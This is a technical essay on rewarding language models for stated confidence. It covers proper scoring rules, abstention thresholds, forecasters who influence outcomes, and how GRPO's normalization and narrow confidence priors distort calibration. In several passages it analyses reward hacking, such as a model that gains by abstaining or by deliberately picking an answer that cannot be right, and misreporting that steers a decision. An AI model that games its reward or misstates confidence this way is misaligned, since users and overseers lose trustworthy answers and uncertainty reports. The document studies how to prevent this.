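| 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 |

Tan and colleagues asked their models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a probability, with 0 becoming 1/202. For this floor they chose a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, which is just small enough that a model gains nothing by choosing a wrong answer. Rounding to whole numbers does little harm to the incentive for honesty, because under a proper scheme the best number to state is still one of the two on either side of the true probability.

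Clipping has little effect unless the weight is also reduced. At a weight of 1 and a floor of 0.01, giving up earns −0.01 instead of 0, which lowers the break-even chance of being right only from 0.648 to 0.642. Reducing the weight to 0.1 is nearly sufficient without clipping, because giving up then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is below about 1 in 8,000.

Reducing the weight also reduces the penalty for poor calibration, but the clipped score's penalty remains comparable to RLCR's. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 90% confidence, its overconfidence lowers its average reward per question by 0.04 under RLCR and by about 0.03 under the logarithmic score with a weight of 0.22.

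### Building safe schemes from abstention thresholds

Instead of checking schemes one at a time, one can construct them so that giving up never pays. The construction starts from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner announces. The expected score for answering is

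p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to train a four-billion-parameter model directly on this quiz. They drew a random threshold for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty. The model barely adjusted its refusals to the threshold. It also refused too often at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

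They then had the model state its confidence c instead, and averaged the quiz score over all thresholds. The stated confidence counts as a decision to answer at every threshold below c and to abstain at every threshold above it. If w(t) is the weight given to threshold t, the rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

The scheme is proper because stating the true probability leads to the best decision at every threshold. Stating 0 amounts to abstaining at every threshold, so the reward is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. At any higher confidence, a right answer earns at least 0 and a wrong answer at most 0.

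Tan and colleagues prove that this recipe is complete. It produces every scheme that meets their condition, provided one may also add a constant to f and a constant no larger than that to g. Here are three examples:

| Weight on threshold t | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Resulting scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | RLCR |
| 1 | c | c + ln(1 − c) | The unbounded scheme above |
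| k/t, for t above ε | k ln(c/ε) | k ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) | Clipped logarithmic score |

Wu and colleagues use a rescaled quiz in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 2t − 1, where t is the confidence threshold. This keeps the penalties from growing without limit as t approaches 1. With this scoring, weighting all thresholds equally gives RLCR.

Their second reward is the clipped logarithmic score. It puts extra weight on thresholds near 0, where a user wants an answer at almost any risk, and near 1, where a user wants only an almost certain answer. They scale it so that a right answer at the highest allowed confidence earns 1. This gives k = 1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is the largest safe weight from the clipping calculation. Without the cut-off at ε, the weight k/t would have an infinite total near t = 0, so the plain logarithmic score doesn't fit the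 construction.

The scheme with equal weights on the original scale comes from *BAS* (2026), which uses it to evaluate language models and stresses its heavy penalty for overconfident errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. Stating 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers its average score under this scheme by 0.077 per question, about twice the 0.038 it loses by stating 0.4. Under RLCR, either error lowers the average score by 0.04. Tan and colleagues arranged safe schemes on a spectrum according to which kind of error they penalize more, and found that the models they trained mostly showed the corresponding biases. A developer can choose among many safe schemes according to which errors matter most.

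Sometimes a developer may want the model to give up when its chances are poor, for instance to avoid spreading falsehoods. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a safe scheme and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe t as the confidence below which abstaining becomes the better choice. But if abstaining counts as a wrong answer, the actual break-even point is higher. Applied to RLCR with t = 0.3, the method gives

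G(p) = (p − 0.3)²

An honest attempt earns least at p = 0.3, but giving up earns G(0) = 0.09, and an honest attempt earns more than that only when p is above 0.6. A break-even point of 0.3 would require setting t to 0.15. Kalai and colleagues' quiz avoids this complication because it scores abstention separately from wrong answers.

### Forecasters who influence the outcome

The early theory of scoring rules excluded this problem by assumption. In 1956, McCarthy stated that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

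Ten years later, Shuford, Albert and Massengill worked out much of the mathematics that confidence rewards now use. According to Tan and colleagues, the three derived integrals for f and g that are almost identical to those built from abstention thresholds, and proposed a truncated logarithmic score. They also considered a constant bonus for including the correct answer among the answers offered. But their general formula covers all proper schemes, including ones that reward giving up.

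Later work dropped the assumption that forecasts have no influence. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that when someone acts on a forecast, the forecaster can earn a higher expected reward by misreporting. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from theirs, a manager will choose whichever of two projects the forecaster rates as more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager chooses the first project, and the forecaster's expected reward under the Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the manager chooses the second, and the expected reward rises to −0.19. The false forecast isn't penalized because the first project never takes place.

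These two rewards are the values of −p(1 − p) at 0.5 and 0.25. The forecaster gains by steering the manager towards the more predictable project, even though that project is more likely to fail. A language model trained on the Brier score alone has the same incentive and more control, since it can choose an answer with no chance of being right.

Boutilier studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision they inform. In his example, a mayor asks about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore the incentive to be honest by choosing payments that form a proper score when added to the forecaster's private benefit. If she doesn't know that benefit exactly, she can only limit how much the forecaster misreports.

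By the same reasoning, a safe confidence reward doesn't guarantee a safe total reward when a language model's training includes other rewards. Suppose a developer adds a small penalty for long responses to RLCR. On a question with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns only 0.01 more than giving up. If the extra text needed for the attempt adds a penalty of 0.02, giving up yields the higher total reward.

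Boutilier also mentions work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can change the probability of an outcome after forecasting it. These experts' situation is even closer to a language model's, although the model usually chooses its answer before stating its confidence. The order matters little for the incentive, because training rewards the whole response.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, unless it is trivial, can guarantee correct forecasts for every way a forecast might affect a decision. For any such rule, a decision maker could respond to honest forecasts by choosing the less predictable option. A confidence reward avoids this result because the influence takes a simple, known form. The model chooses the answer, and the same reward covers both the answer and the confidence.

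One of their positive results closely resembles RLCR. The forecaster receives the benefit that the decision produces, plus a small proper score for accuracy. This works if the range of the accuracy score is smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two decisions. In RLCR, the correctness reward replaces the benefit, but no minimum difference between answers is necessary. The values of p(1 − p) for two answers differ by at most the difference in their probabilities of being right. If k is no greater than 1, the gain in correctness reward from choosing the likelier answer is therefore always at least as large as any increase in the Brier penalty.

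The paper's other solution removes p(1 − p) from the score, so it penalizes the forecaster only for miscalibration, (c − p)². This term has to be estimated from repeated outcomes, and the estimate includes a correction for sample size because the share of successes in a small sample is noisy. With a correctness reward added, G(p) would equal p whatever the weight on calibration, so giving up would never raise the expected reward.

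Outcomes are hard to average for a language model because a given answer to a given question is either always right or always wrong. Repeating the answer therefore gives an estimated p of 0 or 1, and the penalty reduces to the ordinary Brier score. Averaging over different answers to the same question would give a useful estimate, but the model would then learn to report how often it gets the question right instead of how likely its current answer is to be right.

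## Weaker reward for progress on hard questions

Under a safe reward scheme, a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. But the scheme can still reward progress on some questions much more than on others. Under RLCR, a calibrated model with a chance p of being right earns p² on average. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.002 to its reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.018. With a reward for correctness alone, both improvements add 0.01.

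### The slope of the calibrated reward

The gain from a small rise in p is the slope of the calibrated expected reward G(p), which for a proper scheme is f(p) − g(p). It is 1 for the correctness-only reward and 2p for RLCR. For the scheme from *BAS*, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), it is −ln(1 − p). Tan and colleagues call this scheme the Brier-log hybrid. They also built safe schemes that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence (Overconfidence-k) or more (Underconfidence-k), where a larger k means a bigger difference from RLCR. Their formulas give these slopes:

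| Scheme | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Slope at 0.9 divided by slope at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 1 | 1.80 | 9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 2.13 | 15 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 22 |

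In all of these schemes, G rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so its slope averages 1. A scheme that rewards progress more when p is high therefore has to reward it less when p is low. RLCR rewards progress less than the correctness-only reward does when p is below 0.5, and the hybrid does so when p is below 0.63.

Every strictly proper scheme has this tilt to some degree, because G has to curve upwards for honest reporting to earn the highest expected reward. A model that misstates its confidence by a small amount d loses about half the curvature of G times d². The curvature is also the rate at which the slope rises with p. Strengthening the incentive for honesty therefore widens the gap between the rewards for progress on easy and hard questions.

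A larger correctness reward reduces the ratio between the slopes. If a right answer earns A before the Brier penalty, the slope is A − 1 + 2p. With A = 2, the slope is 1.2 at p = 0.1 and 2.8 at p = 0.9, so the ratio falls from 9 at A = 1 to 2.3. With A = 5, it falls to 1.4. But the Brier penalty stays the same size, so honest confidence matters less compared with being right.

### How far the parallel with regression goes

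Like RLCR, the Gaussian likelihood loss rewards a small improvement more where the model already does well. Once the predicted variance matches a residual r, reducing the residual lowers the loss at a rate of 1/r. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Seitzer and colleagues make this comparison, which is inferred from their formulas.

The parallel also holds during training, before the model is calibrated. Under RLCR, a right answer at stated confidence c earns 2c more than a wrong one at the same confidence. If an overconfident model states 0.9 on a hard question, the difference is 1.8. Once the model has learned to state 0.1, the difference falls to 0.2, which weakens the training signal for the answer, much as a larger variance weakens the signal for the mean.

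However, this comparison depends on the choice of scale, because one slope is measured against the chance of success and the other against the size of an error. Halving a residual always lowers the Gaussian loss by 0.69. If progress under RLCR is also measured by halving the error rate, RLCR gives more reward for progress on hard questions. Cutting the error rate from 90% to 45% raises the reward by 0.29, while cutting it from 10% to 5% raises it by only 0.09.

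The differences in strength are also smaller for language models. On the sine wave, fitted points could have 800 times the weight of unfitted ones, whereas RLCR's slope never exceeds 2 and the hybrid's reaches only 6.9 at p = 0.999. RLCR's slope approaches zero as p does, but the model learns little from questions with very low p under any scheme. If p is 0.01, for example, eight responses have a 92% chance of all being wrong.

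The training algorithm can also cancel this tilt toward easy questions. If all responses to a question state the same confidence, their rewards take only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation, so the difference between the two values then doesn't affect the advantages. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues used this division, so the tilt could affect their results.

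### Scoring rules that reward effort

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a forecaster decides whether to put effort into research before making a forecast. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper scoring rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that maximizes the gain in expected score from doing the research. Without these limits, multiplying the scores by a large enough number could make the incentive as strong as desired.

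Suppose a forecaster gives a project a 50% chance of success, and research would change this to either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. Under a Brier score rescaled so that higher is better, the research raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.76. Under a rule that gives 1 if the forecaster is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise, it raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain ten times as large. If the research would change the forecast only to 49% or 51%, the gain under the second rule is a hundred times the gain under the Brier score.

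Li and colleagues prove that the best rule has this form in general. Its expected score is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the forecaster's initial belief. They also prove that the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is an example, can be arbitrarily far from the best rule. But if the designer does not know the initial belief, the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best available choice.

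Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) studied a forecaster who estimates a coin's bias and pays for each flip. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, compares proper scoring rules by an index of how well they encourage precise forecasts. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) extends the theory to forecasters who dislike uncertain payments. Liu and Saona point out that a rule can make honesty optimal and still offer too little for the forecaster to do the research.

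These results support the idea that proper rules can differ greatly in how much work they encourage, but the best rules for forecasters don't suit language models. Research makes a forecaster better informed about an event without changing how likely the event is, so the gain depends on the curvature of G, but when a model gets better at answering, p rises, so the gain depends on the slope of G. The V-shaped rule in the example has a slope of −1 below p = 0.5, which would reward a model for giving up. Adding a correctness reward of 1 would remove that incentive but leave a slope of zero, so a calibrated model would gain nothing from progress until it was right more than half the time.

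The curvature of G does matter when a model learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time and always states 50% confidence, which earns an average reward of 0.25 under RLCR. If it learns to separate its answers into two equal groups that are right 90% and 10% of the time, and states those percentages as its confidence, it earns 0.41 with no change in accuracy. If it stated the same confidence for every question, it would have to be right 64% of the time to earn as much.

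### Accuracy under the safe schemes

If the slope matters in practice, schemes with a steeper tilt should produce lower accuracy on hard questions. Tan and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test. They trained a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, for 500 steps on each of four datasets. The largest effect was on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Scheme | Easy | Medium | Hard |
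|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The schemes rank in the order expected from the slopes, but the pattern across difficulty levels is not the expected one. Compared with the correctness-only reward, the hybrid lowered accuracy by 38% on easy problems, 43% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones. However, the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which problems are hard for Qwen 2.5. They come from another language model's ratings, and Qwen 2.5 did better on "hard" problems than on "medium" ones.

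On the other three datasets, every safe scheme stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the correctness-only reward at every difficulty level. The most informative result comes from the hard problems in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, whose difficulty labels reflect how often a different model solved each problem. Qwen 2.5 solved 8% of these problems before reinforcement learning. At p = 0.08, the hybrid's slope is a twelfth of the correctness-only slope, yet the model solved 31.7% of them after training with the hybrid and 32.3% with the correctness-only reward.

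That comparison may understate the problem. With a different prompt, the original model already solved 24% of the hard problems, so much of the improvement may have come from recovering skills it already had. The model also stated an average confidence of 0.93 on these problems at the start, which would have kept the reward difference between right and wrong answers large until its confidence fell.

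The clearest support for the slope explanation comes from a newer four-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3, on a modified version of HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues removed two of the ten source texts from each question. Easy questions kept both of the relevant texts, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both, so the model had to rely on what it remembered. Another language model judged how often Qwen 3 declined to answer:

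| Scheme | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Declined to answer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 43.4% | 21.3% | 6% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 66.8% | 42.3% | 20.7% | 11% |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 66.1% | 42.8% | 20.9% | 9% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 66.7% | 42.5% | 20.4% | 12% |
| RLCR | 66.4% | 39.8% | 18.9% | 25% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 66.4% | 40.2% | 18.7% | 24% |
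| Brier-log hybrid | 65.9% | 39.1% | 18.1% | 26% |

Accuracy on easy questions was nearly the same under every reward scheme. On hard questions, accuracy fell almost steadily as the tilt got steeper, and it was 15% lower with the hybrid reward than with the correctness-only reward.

Tan and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the models declined to answer more often, which is compatible with the slope explanation. Before training, Qwen 3 declined to answer 27% of the hard questions. Replacing "I don't know" with a guess that has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average with the correctness-only reward, 0.01 with RLCR and 0.005 with the hybrid. Qwen 3 almost stopped declining after training with the correctness-only reward, but declined about as often as before with the schemes that had the steepest tilts. This is not confidence reward hacking, because an honest guess always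 earned more than declining.

Declining to answer could explain the whole loss on hard questions. Under the hybrid, the model declined 20 percentage points more often than with the correctness-only reward, and its accuracy was 3.2 points lower. The extra declined questions would account for that drop if the model would otherwise have answered 16% of them correctly. On medium questions, it would have needed to answer 42% correctly, which is almost its average accuracy there. A model should mostly decline questions it finds harder than average, so something else probably contributed to the loss on medium questions.

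Two other experiments don't show the pattern. Tan and colleagues trained Gemma 4, a small model, on the modified HotpotQA for only 60 steps. It scored 21.0% on hard questions with RLCR and 16.9% with the correctness-only reward. When they trained Qwen 3 on DeepMath, its accuracy was 74% with the hybrid, 70% with RLCR and 45% with the correctness-only reward. But more than half of the correctness-only responses broke the required format, so the 45% is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

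### What else could explain the losses

The hybrid's large loss on DeepMath has several possible causes besides its slope. The penalty for a wrong answer at the highest allowed confidence is 4.3 under the hybrid but 1.0 under RLCR. Tan and colleagues suggest that strong penalties for overconfidence make training favour responses with low confidence. Those responses are also less likely to be right, which leaves fewer correct answers to learn from. In their experiments, accuracy generally rose more slowly under schemes that penalized overconfidence more, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

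The model may also have started declining to answer while it was still overconfident, but Tan and colleagues did not measure how often Qwen 2.5 did so. The results could also be due to chance, since they seem to come from one run per scheme and some runs went visibly wrong. In one discarded RLCR run, the model apparently misread the confidence scale and stated a confidence of about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of steps. Its accuracy kept rising, although a right answer earned only about 0.2 more than a wrong one. This suggests that a model can still learn from a weak reward if the reward is equally weak for every question. The optimizer, a version of Adam, can compensate for that by rescaling its steps, but it can't correct for a reward that is weaker on some questions than on others.

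A better test would first measure how often the untrained model solves each question. One could then train it with the hybrid several times, with and without a fixed bonus for right answers on the questions it rarely solves. The bonus would raise the slope on those questions without changing the penalties for misstated confidence. As a control, other runs would give the same bonus on questions the model usually solves. If the slope causes the loss of accuracy on hard questions, the first bonus should recover much more of it than the second. Counting refusals separately would show whether the model had become better at solving the questions or had only started guessing.

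## How the training algorithm distorts stated confidence

Training can produce dishonest confidence even when honest reports have the highest expected reward, because the algorithm transforms the rewards before using them. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't cause this problem, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which confidence level is reinforced.

### Dividing by the spread

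Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening. In a group of responses, half state 0.7 and half state 0.9. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response gave to the actual outcome, which is the same for the whole group:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for stating 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
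| Advantage of 0.9, without division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 0.9, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Stating 0.9 earns slightly more reward than stating 0.7 when the event happens and much less when it doesn't, so 0.7 is better on average. The division removes this difference in size by giving the rewards the same spread under both outcomes. The higher number then has the higher average advantage because the event happens more often than not. That average would still be +0.4 if the choice were between 0.7 and 0.99.

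Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula for large groups. The average advantage of stating c is

p (r₁(c) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) (r₀(c) − μ₀) / σ₀

Here r₁(c) is the reward for c if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that case. r₀(c), μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't happen. Training therefore replaces the odds of the event, p to 1 − p, with p/σ₁ to (1 − p)/σ₀. In the example, this raises the effective probability from 0.7 to 0.91.

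If all the reports lie close to some value c, then σ₀/σ₁ is about c/(1 − c) under any smooth, strictly proper rule, so the effective odds are about the true odds multiplied by the stated odds. When the true probability is 0.7, a model that states 0.7 is pulled towards 0.84, and once it states 0.84, the target moves to 0.93. This calculation supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that the bias affects strictly proper rules in general. They examined only the logarithmic and Brier scores.

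### Forecasts of coin flips and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested how training affects stated confidence on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random probability of "yes". Their minimal "language model" only chose a probability of "yes", from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. After training with GRPO, it stated 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it.

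They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biological experiments. The model estimated the probability that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. The test questions involved genes whose perturbations were not in the training data.

For comparison, Bereket and Leskovec used two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) compares each reward with a prediction from a second model, while RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares it with the average reward of the other responses in the group.

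| Algorithm | Artificial: ECE | Artificial: AUROC | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Rounding each forecast to yes or no hides the problem, because all four algorithms are then 75% accurate on the artificial questions and 67–68% accurate on the genes.

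The gap on the gene task might be smaller with a different stopping rule. The GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where its forecasts would settle. On the artificial questions, limiting how far each update could change the model, as PPO and GRPO commonly do, made almost no difference to calibration, so they ruled this out as a cause.

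### Reports can also flatten or shift

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. The division multiplies each outcome's probability by the inverse of its reward spread, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The target stays correct only if all the spreads are equal. If the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, the forecast becomes more extreme. Otherwise it can become flatter, or probability can shift from one outcome to another.

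In one example, three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Half of the model's forecasts are 60/20/20 and the other half are 40/40/20. The forecasts agree on the third outcome, so their Brier scores hardly differ when it occurs. The training algorithm divides by this small spread, which gives the third outcome a large weight and changes the effective target to about 33/13/53.

A target can also be too flat when there are only two outcomes. If the true probability is 0.7 but the model's reports cluster around 0.4, the effective target is 0.61. The target rises as the reports rise and eventually passes 0.7.

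In practice, Ye and colleagues found that forecasts became too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. These are the Brier scores on later events, where the score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes and can reach 2:

| Reward used in training | With division | Without division |
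|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. In the first row, about half of the gap comes from invalid outputs, which received the worst possible score. Training with the division produced 121 of these among 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 without it. The second row is better evidence of distorted probabilities, because the numbers of invalid outputs were similar (10 and 13). Among valid forecasts, the division mostly harmed calibration and made no statistically significant difference to how often the outcome rated most likely was correct.

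### When each response has its own answer

In these forecasting tasks, all responses in a group share one outcome. Under RLCR, each response contains its own answer, so a group can include both right and wrong answers. The division then rescales all responses in a group by the same amount, but still gives some groups much more influence over confidence than others.

Suppose eight responses state confidences that average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all eight answers are right, the rewards differ only because of the stated confidence, and the rewards' standard deviation is about 0.01. If one answer is wrong, the rewards' standard deviation is about 0.6. Because the algorithm divides by this standard deviation, the same difference in confidence between two right answers counts about 60 times as much when all eight answers are right.

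If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups will contain only right answers. These groups push confidence up strongly, while the mixed groups barely push it down. On questions the model usually gets wrong, groups with only wrong answers push confidence towards zero.

Some training setups discard a question's group of sampled answers if they are all right or all wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this filter for RLCR and two other methods. The filter removes the groups with the strongest distortion, but it makes the remaining sample unrepresentative, which pulls stated confidence towards 50%. For a question with a 90% success rate, only 82% of the answers in the remaining groups are right, and for one with a 10% success rate, 18% are right.

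These effects follow from the formulas, but there are fewer experiments on a model's confidence in its own answers than on forecasts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by an average of 0.06.

The division also has benefits. It makes training less sensitive to reward scale, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), it helped a model learn a maze task from fewer samples. Neither Damani et al. nor Tan et al. used it in training, so it can't explain any miscalibration in their results.

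### Confidence that the reward ignores

When Tan and colleagues trained Gemma 4 on the modified HotpotQA with a correctness-only reward, its average confidence rose from 76% to 98%, while its accuracy rose only from 30% to 40%. ECE worsened from 0.46 to 0.59. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, so the stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Training with a correctness-only reward doesn't always make calibration worse. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. On eight mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 59% to 64% and ECE improved slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32. On eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge, accuracy fell from 45% to 44% and ECE worsened from 0.47 to 0.52. The model remained severely overconfident on both sets.

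If the model writes its confidence as a number after its answer, the reward for that answer is the same whichever number follows. The direct updates to the numbers' probabilities therefore cancel out when averaged over all the numbers the model might write. They don't raise confidence on average, even though right answers tend to come with higher numbers and training reinforces the whole response.

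Confidence can still change because updates that improve the answers also alter parameters that determine the confidence. The updates to the confidence numbers themselves cancel only on average, so one number can become more common by chance in a finite sample. Over many updates, this drift can leave the model using very few numbers. Neither study tested these explanations.

### A narrow range of starting values

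A reward for calibration can correct overconfidence only if the model sometimes states a lower confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3, before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues call this initial distribution the confidence prior. To show how it slows learning, they treat the stated confidence as a choice from a list of numbers. The model gives each number a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. If it states the i-th number with probability πᵢ, the gradient of the expected reward for that number's logit is

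πᵢ × (expected reward for that number − average expected reward)

For the Brier score, the difference in parentheses is at most 1, so the gradient is at most πᵢ. If one number has probability 1 − ε, the sizes of the gradients for all the numbers add up to at most 2ε.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The gradient for 0.3 is about 0.004. If the two numbers were equally likely, it would be 0.11, about 25 times as large. Also, in 92% of groups of eight responses, every response would state 0.95, so the algorithm would have nothing to compare it with.

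The bound implies that learning starts slowly, but it can speed up because the gradient for a better number grows as the model states that number more often. The problem is more serious if the model never states a number close to the right one. If the lowest confidence it states is 0.8 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, its expected Brier penalty is at least 0.25 higher than if it honestly reported 0.3.

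During training with RLCR and two similar methods, calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model shifted probability among a few common confidence values until its average confidence was about right, without learning to tell which answers were correct. The trained RLCR model's accuracy was 91% on one set of mathematics problems and 52% on a harder set, but its average confidence was only about 10 percentage points lower on the harder set.

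The benchmark results are better. RLCR raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 in mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on the other tasks, so the model did learn to separate correct from incorrect answers to some extent. It also stated up to about five different confidence values across eight responses to the same question. The main limitation may therefore be that these values were mostly high, rather than that there were so few.

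### A supervised warm start

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each response with a new target. The target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, if the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one.

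Of these confidence targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the same number of examples for each target value. They trained the model to imitate the stated confidence in every example, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones. The model thus learned to state low confidence without learning to copy wrong solutions.

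| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

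The warm start also improved the average ECE and AUROC of the four other confidence-training methods that Wang and colleagues tested. It roughly doubled the number of different confidence values per question during reinforcement learning.

These gains are consistent with the exploration argument but don't prove it. CalibSFT alone had already lowered ECE in mathematics to the level RLCR reached, so reinforcement learning started from a model that was better calibrated and also used more of the scale. Either difference could explain the improvement.

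### Runs that stayed near 0.1

In one RLCR run, Qwen 2.5 apparently misread the confidence scale and kept stating about 10 out of 100 while its accuracy rose. Tan and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a correctness-only reward and with one of their safe schemes that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence. When they repeated the runs from the same starting model, the problem mostly disappeared.

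The reward may have reinforced the model's underconfidence. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time, RLCR gives it an average reward of 0.16 for stating an honest 0.4, 0.07 for stating 0.1, and −0.09 for stating 0.9. If its responses include only 0.1 and 0.9, training favours 0.1. Once every response states 0.1, the model gets no reward signal favouring 0.4.

This can't explain the run with the correctness-only reward, because stated confidence didn't affect that reward. Random drift or a side effect of learning to answer better is a more plausible cause there.

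### How this differs from a stuck regression network

The regression network that got stuck on the sine wave was also in a poor but locally stable state, caused by its predicted variance. A language model can instead get stuck because it almost never states the better confidence, so that number gets little or no training signal.

In a mean-variance network, a single residual shows whether raising or lowering the variance would reduce the loss, without testing different variances. GRPO uses only the rewards for the confidence numbers the model wrote, although the Brier formula could also give the reward for any other number after the same answer.

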